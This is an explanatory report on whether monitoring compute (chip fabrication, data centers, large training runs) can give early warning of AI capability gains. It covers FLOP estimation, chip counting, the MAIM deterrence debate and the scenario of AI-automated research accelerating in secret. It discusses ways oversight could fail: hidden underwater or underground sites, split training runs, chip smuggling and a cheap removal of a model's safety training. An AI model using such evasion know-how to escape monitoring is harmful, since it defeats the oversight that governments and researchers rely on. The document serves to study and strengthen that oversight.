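# Chip fabrication and large training runs as visible signs of AI progress, and how well compute monitoring tracks capability

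## What computing power is and how it could reveal AI progress

Computing power, or compute, is the work that computer chips do to build and run artificial intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts it as one of three inputs to AI progress, along with algorithms and data. Compute is the most obviously physical of the three. The chips have to be made in a factory, housed in a building and supplied with electricity, and people outside the AI companies can see a fair amount of this. Governments and researchers therefore watch compute as a stand-in for how capable AI systems are becoming, which is harder to observe.

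### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Making one starts with AI chips, which carry out many simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Semiconductor factories, or fabs, produce the chips, and other plants add the fast memory and packaging needed to make them usable. A developer, or a cloud company that rents to it, then connects thousands of these chips into a cluster inside a data center. By 2025 the largest clusters held more than 100,000 chips and their hardware cost billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

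The cluster first does pretraining. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Post-training comes next and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Running a trained model is called inference. Much of it is done to answer customers' questions, but post-training needs inference too, because the model has to generate its attempts before they can be scored.

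These stages differ in how many chips they occupy and how fully they use them. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that pretraining took about 235,000 of the roughly 250,000 chip-hours used to train one small model, on up to 512 Nvidia A100 chips over 23 days. A later stage, which the developers call mid-training, took 12,000 chip-hours on 64 chips, which ran at 8% of their peak speed, compared with 21% in pretraining. Anyone who detected the pretraining run for a model like this would have detected nearly all of its training. The proportions have changed for frontier models. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described post-training as having grown until its cost was becoming comparable to that of pretraining, and OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the new model to "big bets" on both.

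Developing a model also takes compute for the experiments, failed attempts and evaluations around the final training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. Published figures for "training compute" usually exclude this surrounding work. Epoch AI, the research institute whose estimates most of the field uses, says that its own comparisons leave it out.

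### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures a total amount of arithmetic, like distance, and FLOP/s measures how fast hardware does it, like speed. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) cites Nvidia's specification for the A100 chip, a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The A100's successor, the H100, reaches about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s.

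Because chips differ so much, analysts often convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing capacity. An A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100, and Cottier and colleagues count Google's TPU v4 as 0.28. The conversion depends on the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so two tallies of the same chips can differ if one uses 8-bit figures and the other uses 16-bit figures.

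There are two main ways to estimate how many operations a training run took. One starts from the model. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every token, the rule is:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) credits this approximation to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on how performance depends on scale. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter per token. To learn from the prediction, it works backward through its layers, calculating how each parameter contributed to the error and what error to pass down to the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction, so together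 they add four, for a total of six.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute in FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so utilization in large training runs is typically 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

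GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the standard example. OpenAI kept the details to itself. Four months later the industry analysts Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published what they had gathered from their sources, and the contents soon leaked. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost, has the numbers as about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilization. With middling values:

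25,000 chips × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI lists the training run at 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The run comes to 57 million A100-hours, the figure that *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses.

The parameter rule gives a similar answer, with one adjustment. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the network. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them in use at a time, and 13 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters count. Six times 222 billion times 13 trillion is 1.7 × 10²⁵, and the parts of the network that every token passes through would raise that somewhat. (Someone who put in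 all 1.8 trillion would get 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times too much.)

The agreement between the GPT-4 estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because both use inputs from the same leak. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, for which the 90% interval extends a factor of about 31 in either direction. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a better check because more of its details are public. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its parameter and token counts. Its 16,000 H100s running for 72 days would yield the same total at about 38% utilization, which is well within the normal range.

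For many recent models, outsiders have neither set of inputs. Epoch AI then estimates compute from the model's test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. In trials on models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates, which include those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they are themselves based on measures of capability.

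### Growth since GPT-4

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In total, it has grown by a factor of about 10,000. Epoch AI found that more chips per run, better chips and longer runs all contributed, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018.

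GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) relays in the newsletter post *AI*. This is close to 50 times the estimate for GPT-4. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. A factor of 50 over the three and a half years between the two releases is only about threefold growth a year, noticeably slower than the general trend. This may be partly because Epoch AI's trend follows the five largest models at any given time and begins in 2020, while this comparison uses two models from a single company.

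Training runs the size of GPT-4's were once extraordinary, but Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 of them every month.

### From the factory to the model

An observer who wants to infer AI capability from compute has to reason from factory output to the stock of chips, then to data centers, training runs and finally capability. Each step relies on a different assumption.

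At the factory, an observer must know how many AI chips were made and how powerful they were. Unit counts alone are misleading because chips differ in power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 65% more Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing capacity of those shipments doubled. Capacity grew faster because the mix shifted to stronger chips. The observer must also be sure that no sizable producer has been missed.

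Working out the stock of chips from production figures requires tracing the chips to their owners, and smuggling makes this harder. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggled chips still provide computing power, but an observer who relied on the exporter's records would not know where they are.

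Tracking computing power at the data center stage requires knowing where it is and who uses it, and the user is often not the owner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The world's stock of chips can therefore grow quickly without frontier developers getting much of the increase, and these developers can expand quickly even when the total stock grows slowly, by taking a larger share.

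Inferring a training run from a data center is harder still, because a site's capacity limits the size of a run there but doesn't show whether one took place. The arithmetic is easy with enough disclosed detail. Epoch AI allows 1,700 watts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, so a site with 27 megawatts of capacity has room for about 16,000 of them. If they train for 72 days at 40% utilization, they do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which describes the Llama 3.1 405B run. But the 72-day figure came from Meta. To an outside observer, the same site could have been serving customers or running hundreds of small experiments. A developer can also spread one large run over several sites.

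Inferring capability from compute requires a reasonably steady relationship between the two. Research on scaling laws supports such a relationship for models built in the same way, but methods change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of two to six each year, meaning that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by that factor. On those figures, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a much more capable model than a run of the same size a year earlier, and observing the chips or the building would not reveal the difference.

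Chip sales, data centers and training runs have grown at different rates. The capacity of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, which is more than threefold a year. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, though that rate was measured over a longer period. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while if developers commit a rising share of their hardware to the largest run or let it run longer. Because neither can continue forever, growth in training compute could slow even if chip production kept growing at the same rate.

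### When a measurement counts as an early warning

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the thing people use it to predict. Economists use building permits as a leading indicator because builders apply for them before they hire anyone. Compute would be used to predict a marked rise in what AI systems can do. How well an indicator works depends on how early it changes, how often it misses a rise, and how often it gives a false alarm.

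How early a sign is should be counted from the day outsiders can read the measurement. The best-known figures for training compute came out after the models they describe. Those for GPT-4 appeared four months after its release, and the New York Times figures for GPT-6 Astra appeared on October 15, 2026, about a month after its release. Construction is a much more promising early sign, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. However, inferring anything about a model from a half-finished building takes more assumptions than inferring it from training compute.

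A miss is a rise in capability that the indicator did not show. GPT-5, released in 2025, looks like a miss to anyone tracking only the size of pretraining runs. It used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer, but was better at reasoning.

GPT-4.5 may be an example of the opposite error, a false alarm, in which the indicator jumps but capability does not follow. It was a big pretraining effort, and its release disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. An observer who waits for a tenfold jump will raise fewer false alarms than one who reacts to every new cluster, but will miss more advances.

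Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the long upward trend in both compute and capability is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both have risen every year since 2020, so a forecaster who knew nothing about chips and predicted better models each year would always have been right. The informative periods are when capability growth sped up or slowed down, because only then could someone watching compute have known something the forecaster did not.

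## The argument that only chip making and large training runs are visible

The case for watching compute usually runs like this:

1. Building a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute.
2. That much compute takes scarce chips, gathered at sites that outsiders can find.
3. Developers can copy or hide the other inputs to AI progress, or carry them in their heads. These are algorithms, data, skill and post-training methods.
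4. Outsiders who want to follow AI progress should therefore watch chip making and large training runs.

The fullest source for this argument is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It was written by nineteen researchers from universities, nonprofits and industry, whose main interest was whether governments could use compute to oversee AI. Several worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by some of the same people, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about that connection healthy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that compute is the easiest input to detect and govern, which is a weaker claim than that it is the only visible one, and accepts that some other inputs also leave traces.

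### The support for each premise

The first premise is well supported for general-purpose models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from spending more on larger clusters. Growth through spending requires more chips and bigger buildings, so it is more visible than growth through better chips alone, which could happen in existing buildings.

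The premise is weaker for specialized models. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, under a hundredth of the training compute estimated for GPT-4.

The second premise holds for sites large enough for frontier training. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling, and only about 140 data centers in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. A determined government might still hide such a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, an underwater site with the capacity of 100,000 H100s. It concludes that the site is feasible only under demanding conditions, chiefly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. The site might escape detection completely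 once it was running. Satellites would be more likely to detect it during construction or repairs, if someone was using them to watch the cable-laying ships and the yards where workers built the hulls. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain, and their builders could pass the digging off as mining.

The third premise relies on algorithms being easier to share than computing hardware. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and attempts to prevent this have mostly failed. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Hardware can't spread this way, because chip time that one developer uses is not available to another.

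Inventing a better algorithm can take too little compute to leave much of a trace. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published unusually full accounts of their methods. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper. Nine took a negligible number of operations. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design that today's language models use, ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of GPT-4's training compute.

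These figures probably understate the compute used. Barnett counted only successful, published experiments, and left out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Later tests of the same ideas at scale would add more. The compute behind a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is about a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They expect that smaller sites may escape notice.

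The first three premises are largely right, at least for now. They don't fully support the conclusion, because finding a data center does not identify the models inside it, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Compute could also be the easiest input to observe but a poor guide to capability, if most of the change in capability came from inputs that outsiders could not see.

### Four properties of compute

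Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties that make compute unusually easy to govern.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces.

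The report rates each input to AI as high, medium or low on each property. Compute rates high on all four. Data and algorithms rate low on detectability, and so does the finished model, which is a file that people can copy. Talent rates medium on detectability, since people have employers and publication records, but low on quantifiability. Citation counts, for example, are a crude measure of what a researcher can contribute.

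Detectability and quantifiability are the two properties most directly relevant to monitoring AI progress. Excludability matters for control, because a government that can withhold chips could have strong reasons to regulate through them even if it learned little about what models can do by counting them. Concentration helps with both monitoring and control, since there are few factories to follow.

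### Limits that the report acknowledges

Sastry and colleagues expect compute to become less useful for oversight as algorithms and chips improve, and if developers learn to split one training run among many smaller data centers. All three changes let a developer reach the same capability with less visible equipment.

Defenders of compute monitoring distinguish a fixed level of capability from the frontier. A model as good as GPT-4 gets easier to build every year, and eventually outsiders will not be able to tell who could build one. But developers with the most chips can use the same improvements to build something better. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, the leading ones should come from a small number of companies with very large supplies of chips. Monitoring compute would then still help identify the likely leaders, even when it could no longer identify everyone able to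 match last year's models. This defense fails if scaling stops working well or if training no longer needs large sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden data centers would be the first kind of monitoring to fail, because small data centers resemble ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Tracking new chips from the factory would remain effective for longer, because few companies can make them and a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today. On this analysis, chip making should remain visible after training sites have become hard to find. The weak point is the chips already sold, at least hundreds of thousands of which have no known owner.

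Some changes to a model take very little compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used one GPU to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released publicly. The modified model answered most harmful requests, and a count of the world's chips would not have revealed the change.

It is also hard to tell what the chips are being used for. Even in 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that most AI compute went to running models rather than training them, and that most large data centers held general-purpose hardware. They describe compute estimates based on public information as coarse. Such estimates can identify who has a lot of compute, but they are not enough on their own for close oversight.

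### Other signs that outsiders can see

Outsiders can observe AI companies' hiring, contracts and products as well as their chips. However, before a new capability appears, most of the large visible signs involve chips, buildings and power.

| Sign | When it appears | Size of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Well before the capability | Large |
| Power contracts and permits | Well before | Large |
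| Hiring and layoffs | Before or after | Small |
| A fall in publication | Usually before | Small and ambiguous |
| Product releases | After | Large |
| Open weights | After | Large |
| Leaks and whistleblowers | Before or after | Irregular, occasionally very large |

Capital spending and power contracts are earlier evidence of the same compute and share its weaknesses as a sign of AI progress, so they are not really exceptions to the argument.

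*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests watching the mix of jobs at AI companies. A company that laid off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists might expect to automate the engineers' work soon. This sign could easily come too late, though, because AI systems might take over the work before the company changed its hiring. Treaty designers have shown limited interest in it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which two include monitoring where researchers work and six include satellite surveillance.

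A fall in publication might show that a company has found something worth hiding, but the company may also be publishing less because it has more competitors or more careful lawyers. OpenAI, for example, disclosed much less about how it built GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2. Once the leading companies have all stopped publishing, outsiders can't observe any further fall.

Product releases give the most direct evidence of capability, since anyone can test the product, but they come late. According to Toner and colleagues, companies often use new models in their own research before the public gets them. Even after a release, people who only chat with a model can miss how much it has improved. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* describes an early comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which AI agents beat human experts at two hours of work, while the median engineer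 won over longer periods.

Open weights, the published parameters of a model, reveal more than an ordinary product does because outsiders can run and study the model themselves. Arnold (2025) observes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that leading Chinese companies increasingly release models this way, which gives American intelligence agencies a view of their work. When developers also publish their methods, they expose some of the algorithmic progress that the third premise treats as hidden. Barnett could compile his catalog only because Meta and DeepSeek had published their methods. Outsiders get both the weights and the methods only after training has finished.

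Only leaks could expose a hidden method before any product used it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) groups them with spies, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, and rates such intelligence as highly feasible within a year. Five of the eight treaty proposals include protections for whistleblowers. But leaks are unpredictable, and their absence is weak evidence that a company has nothing to reveal. The GPT-4 details leaked months after the model's release. Small projects are even less likely to leak, because fewer people know about them.

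### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of international security described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), depends heavily on how much rivals can see of each other's AI projects. It assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one country dominate the others. A rival that saw such a project coming would have a strong reason to sabotage it. It might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, then escalate to missile strikes on data centers if these failed. If every major power expected this response, none would have much to gain from racing ahead.

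The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. But under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack, so they have to recognize the project in time. The clearest trigger Hendrycks and his coauthors offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next.

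Arnold, a political scientist, argues that rivals can't see each other's AI progress well enough for this to work. American analysts might notice China stockpiling chips and prepare an attack, when China was building a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model architecture that put China ahead without any unusual purchase of chips. He also expects progress to come in sudden bursts and to involve many laboratories at once. Spying on all of them could itself cause a crisis, particularly since information gathered to monitor a rival is also useful for overtaking it.

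His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers spent on frontier models. The release surprised senior US officials and many AI developers. It is good evidence that compute can mislead observers about who is close behind the leader, but weaker evidence that a new leader could appear without much compute. R1 was largely a case of catching up, which Sastry and colleagues expected to get cheaper.

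The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that automated AI research would be a bad trigger for sabotage because it comes very late and has no sharp beginning. Companies hand research tasks to AI a few at a time, and a model that writes ordinary software well is probably also useful for AI research. Post-training can add abilities that the developer did not foresee. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular because the threat needs a trigger that the rival can monitor, and the rival could monitor this one only after the threat had secured inspections.

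The essay's solution is to move the red line back to advanced chip fabrication or to the concentration of chips in data centers, since rivals could monitor either one. But the rule would also block beneficial uses of the hardware, because nobody would know at that stage what it was for.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not countries adopt MAIM. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that frontier data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable state can find out what they are doing. They also think deterrence can work with an imprecise red line, and that countries could begin with espionage and develop formal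 inspections later.

The point about lax security may well be correct, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection, because a country that learns about automated research by breaking into a company's computers is not learning about it from chips or buildings. Rivals would also see less if companies improved their defenses. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, argues that people who favor MAIM might therefore want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can keep monitoring them.

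China could also track American AI work accurately and still fail to see its significance, because, as Delaney notes, many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then disrupt American AI development, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the dynamics of MAIM will delay AI by at least six months. These estimates are one analyst's judgment, and are useful mainly for showing how much else must happen after a rival notices a project before AI is delayed.

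### Whether progress could accelerate in secret

The strongest challenge to monitoring compute is that AI progress could speed up dramatically inside a company while little changed outside. Toner and colleagues report that participants in the July 2025 workshop, who included researchers from frontier companies, broadly agreed that this was possible but disagreed widely about how likely it was.

In the most dramatic version, AI systems first make a company's research perhaps 20% more productive. That research produces better systems, which take over more of the work, and the productivity gain grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold or more. The company keeps its best models for internal use because they are more valuable there. Outsiders notice only when the systems start operating in the wider world.

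None of this requires a new building at the start, because the company can use data centers it already has. The growth in capability would come from better methods, which leave little trace. Automation would also reduce the number of employees who knew enough to leak.

There are three reasons to doubt the scenario. Research may get harder more quickly than AI makes it more productive, so that progress levels off. The work that AI can't do may also limit the overall speedup, as described by Amdahl's law in computer science. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast. Or the work might keep expanding, with each advance creating new tasks that AI could not yet do. Progress could then be very rapid, but people would stay closely involved, and more of them would be there to notice it.

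Compute could also be a bottleneck. If automated researchers need many more experiments to make progress, the company will need more chips to run them. It could divert chips from serving customers for a while, but sustained growth would eventually require buying more. Those purchases would make the acceleration visible, though perhaps after much of it had happened. A company that keeps its best models secret also gives up sales and has less to show investors.

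Even a successful acceleration might not affect the outside world immediately. AI systems that were excellent at AI research could still need large amounts of real-world data, or slow trial and error, before they were good at medicine or manufacturing. Toner and colleagues think this delay could give governments time to act. Governments could use that time only if someone had told them that the acceleration was under way.

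More evidence may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away results that seemed to favor the other. For example, when AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, skeptics saw a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress saw a software problem that developers would soon fix.

The workshop still produced a list of things worth measuring. Tests of how well AI performs research tasks could give early warning, because a model has to be capable of the work before a company can rely on it. Three other measures would show what was actually happening, usually with some delay: the share of experiments that AI systems design, the size of the tasks that staff hand over to them, and the gap between the best internal model and the best public one. Companies hold most of these figures, and at the time of the report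 outsiders depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to release.

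## Counting AI chips from factory to buyer

The companies that make AI chips are easier to follow than AI research because most report to investors every quarter. None of those reports gives a full count of AI chips, so outsiders build one from revenue figures, prices and analysts' estimates. The most complete public attempt is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. According to the dataset's *Methodology*, the designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, at least half of them in that year. Epoch AI found that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1). If sales grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 in 2026, the total by now would be around 45 to 55 million.

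### Lithography and logic wafers

Factories make advanced chips by printing circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimeters across. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML is publicly listed, so outsiders can follow its sales and roughly where they go. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. The number of EUV machines limits how many advanced wafers the world can make, but the same machine can print AI chips or phone chips.

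TSMC, the next company in the chain, is nearly as dominant, with around 90% of the world's capacity for making chips at 5 nanometers and finer, as the leading AI chips require. Samsung and Intel trail it at 3 nanometers, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity*. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, produces AI chips with a process roughly equivalent to TSMC's older 7-nanometer one.

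TSMC reports its wafer revenue by process generation, so the number of wafers it sells can be estimated from the price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, it took in $8.0 billion from 3-nanometer wafers, which at about $20,000 each is roughly 400,000 wafers. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's chip components dataset reports that Epoch's 2025 figures are 4–13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which is close agreement for estimates of this kind.

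The wafer count is a poor guide to AI chip production. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four together. AI chip production could have doubled without an obvious change in TSMC's total. The count will become a better guide if AI chips take a larger share of these wafers, which may already be happening. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its target for 3-nanometer capacity to 165,000 wafers a month, and I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* describes a shortage that has spread from packaging to 3-nanometer wafers.

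### Memory and packaging

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic and feed it data. According to Epoch AI, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. Micron has disclosed its HBM revenue in some quarters, and SK Hynix has sometimes disclosed HBM's share of its memory revenue. Dividing either company's HBM revenue by its estimated market share gives the size of the market, about $11 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. The four American designers used about 90% of that year's supply.

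Little HBM goes to anyone but the four designers, so large purchases by other buyers stand out. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not match 36% of the supply, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to them in that month alone, which would explain $1.3–1.7 billion of the gap. By the next quarter, the unexplained share had dropped to 15%. This is the strongest argument for counting at several steps of the chain, because a mismatch between two steps can expose purchases that neither count would show alone. But analysts explained this mismatch afterward, and with the help of press reports.

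The last manufacturing step joins the logic and memory on a shared base, using a TSMC process called CoWoS. TSMC controls nearly all of this capacity and doesn't publish figures for it. Industry analysts put it at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 35,000–40,000 a year earlier. The four designers took about 87% of the 2025 supply. An earlier calculation by Epoch AI, with different assumptions about timing, put their share above 90%. Orders that TSMC can't fill have begun to go to other packaging companies, including Amkor and Intel, so an observer will soon have to follow more firms for the same coverage.

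### From packaging capacity to H100-equivalents

Packaging is the most convenient place to start a calculation, because nearly every leading AI chip passes through it and few other products do. Take Nvidia's B300, its main product in late 2025. Each package holds two logic dies of about 800 square millimeters and eight memory stacks, each 11 millimeters square. That comes to almost 2,600 square millimeters, a square a little over 5 centimeters on a side, and about 16 of those fit on a round 300-millimeter wafer. Suppose that 95% of packages survive the process. At the capacity of late 2025:

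chips per month ≈ wafers per month × packages per wafer × yield ≈ 70,000 × 16 × 0.95 ≈ 1.06 million

A B300 can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a month's output would be 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

Actual shipments were much lower. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 that add up to 4.4 million H100-equivalents for the four American designers, or about 1.5 million a month. The estimate was too high partly because chips sold in that quarter had been packaged about eight weeks earlier, when capacity was nearer 62,000 wafers a month, and partly because the designers used only about 85% of that capacity. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to 2 million a month. Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from less powerful chips made on the same lines and from finished chips that had not been sold.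 Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s, an older model, in stock at the end of the year.

Assuming that all capacity goes to the best available chip therefore gives an upper limit, which in this case was nearly twice the true figure. A better estimate requires knowing which chips the lines were making.

Forecasts of CoWoS capacity for 2026 also vary. Analysts expected it to reach 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, which implies 0.9 to 1.1 million wafers over the year if growth was steady. But Zeng gives TSMC's target as 125,000 a month, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a report that Nvidia alone had booked 800,000–850,000 wafers for 2026. If Nvidia kept its 2025 share of about 59%, the total would be 1.4 million. The highest of these annual totals is about 50% above the lowest, and estimating the number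 of chips requires further assumptions.

### From chip designers to users

Epoch AI tracks six chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. It thinks the others, such as Microsoft, Intel and the startup Cerebras, probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch splits the company's reported AI computing revenue among its products, using what executives tell investors, and then divides by average prices. This gives an estimate of 541,000 B300s for the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% range of 461,000 to 638,000. Google pays Broadcom to produce its chips, so for Google, Epoch starts from Broadcom's revenue and a model of what each chip costs to make.

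Companies occasionally disclose chip counts that can be used to check estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, in both cases outside China. Epoch AI's model gave estimates of 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon was less accurate. Based partly on the size of Amazon's data centers, it put the number of Trainium2 chips deployed at 2.5 million, and Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. The estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, while most of the dataset's 90% ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

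Chips usually go from the designer to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. According to one 2023 estimate, servers that Nvidia assembled itself brought in only about a fifth of its data center revenue. Server revenue is hard to convert into a number of chips because the price of a server also covers other processors, networking and assembly. This stage adds little to the count, but it is where the designer loses track of many chips.

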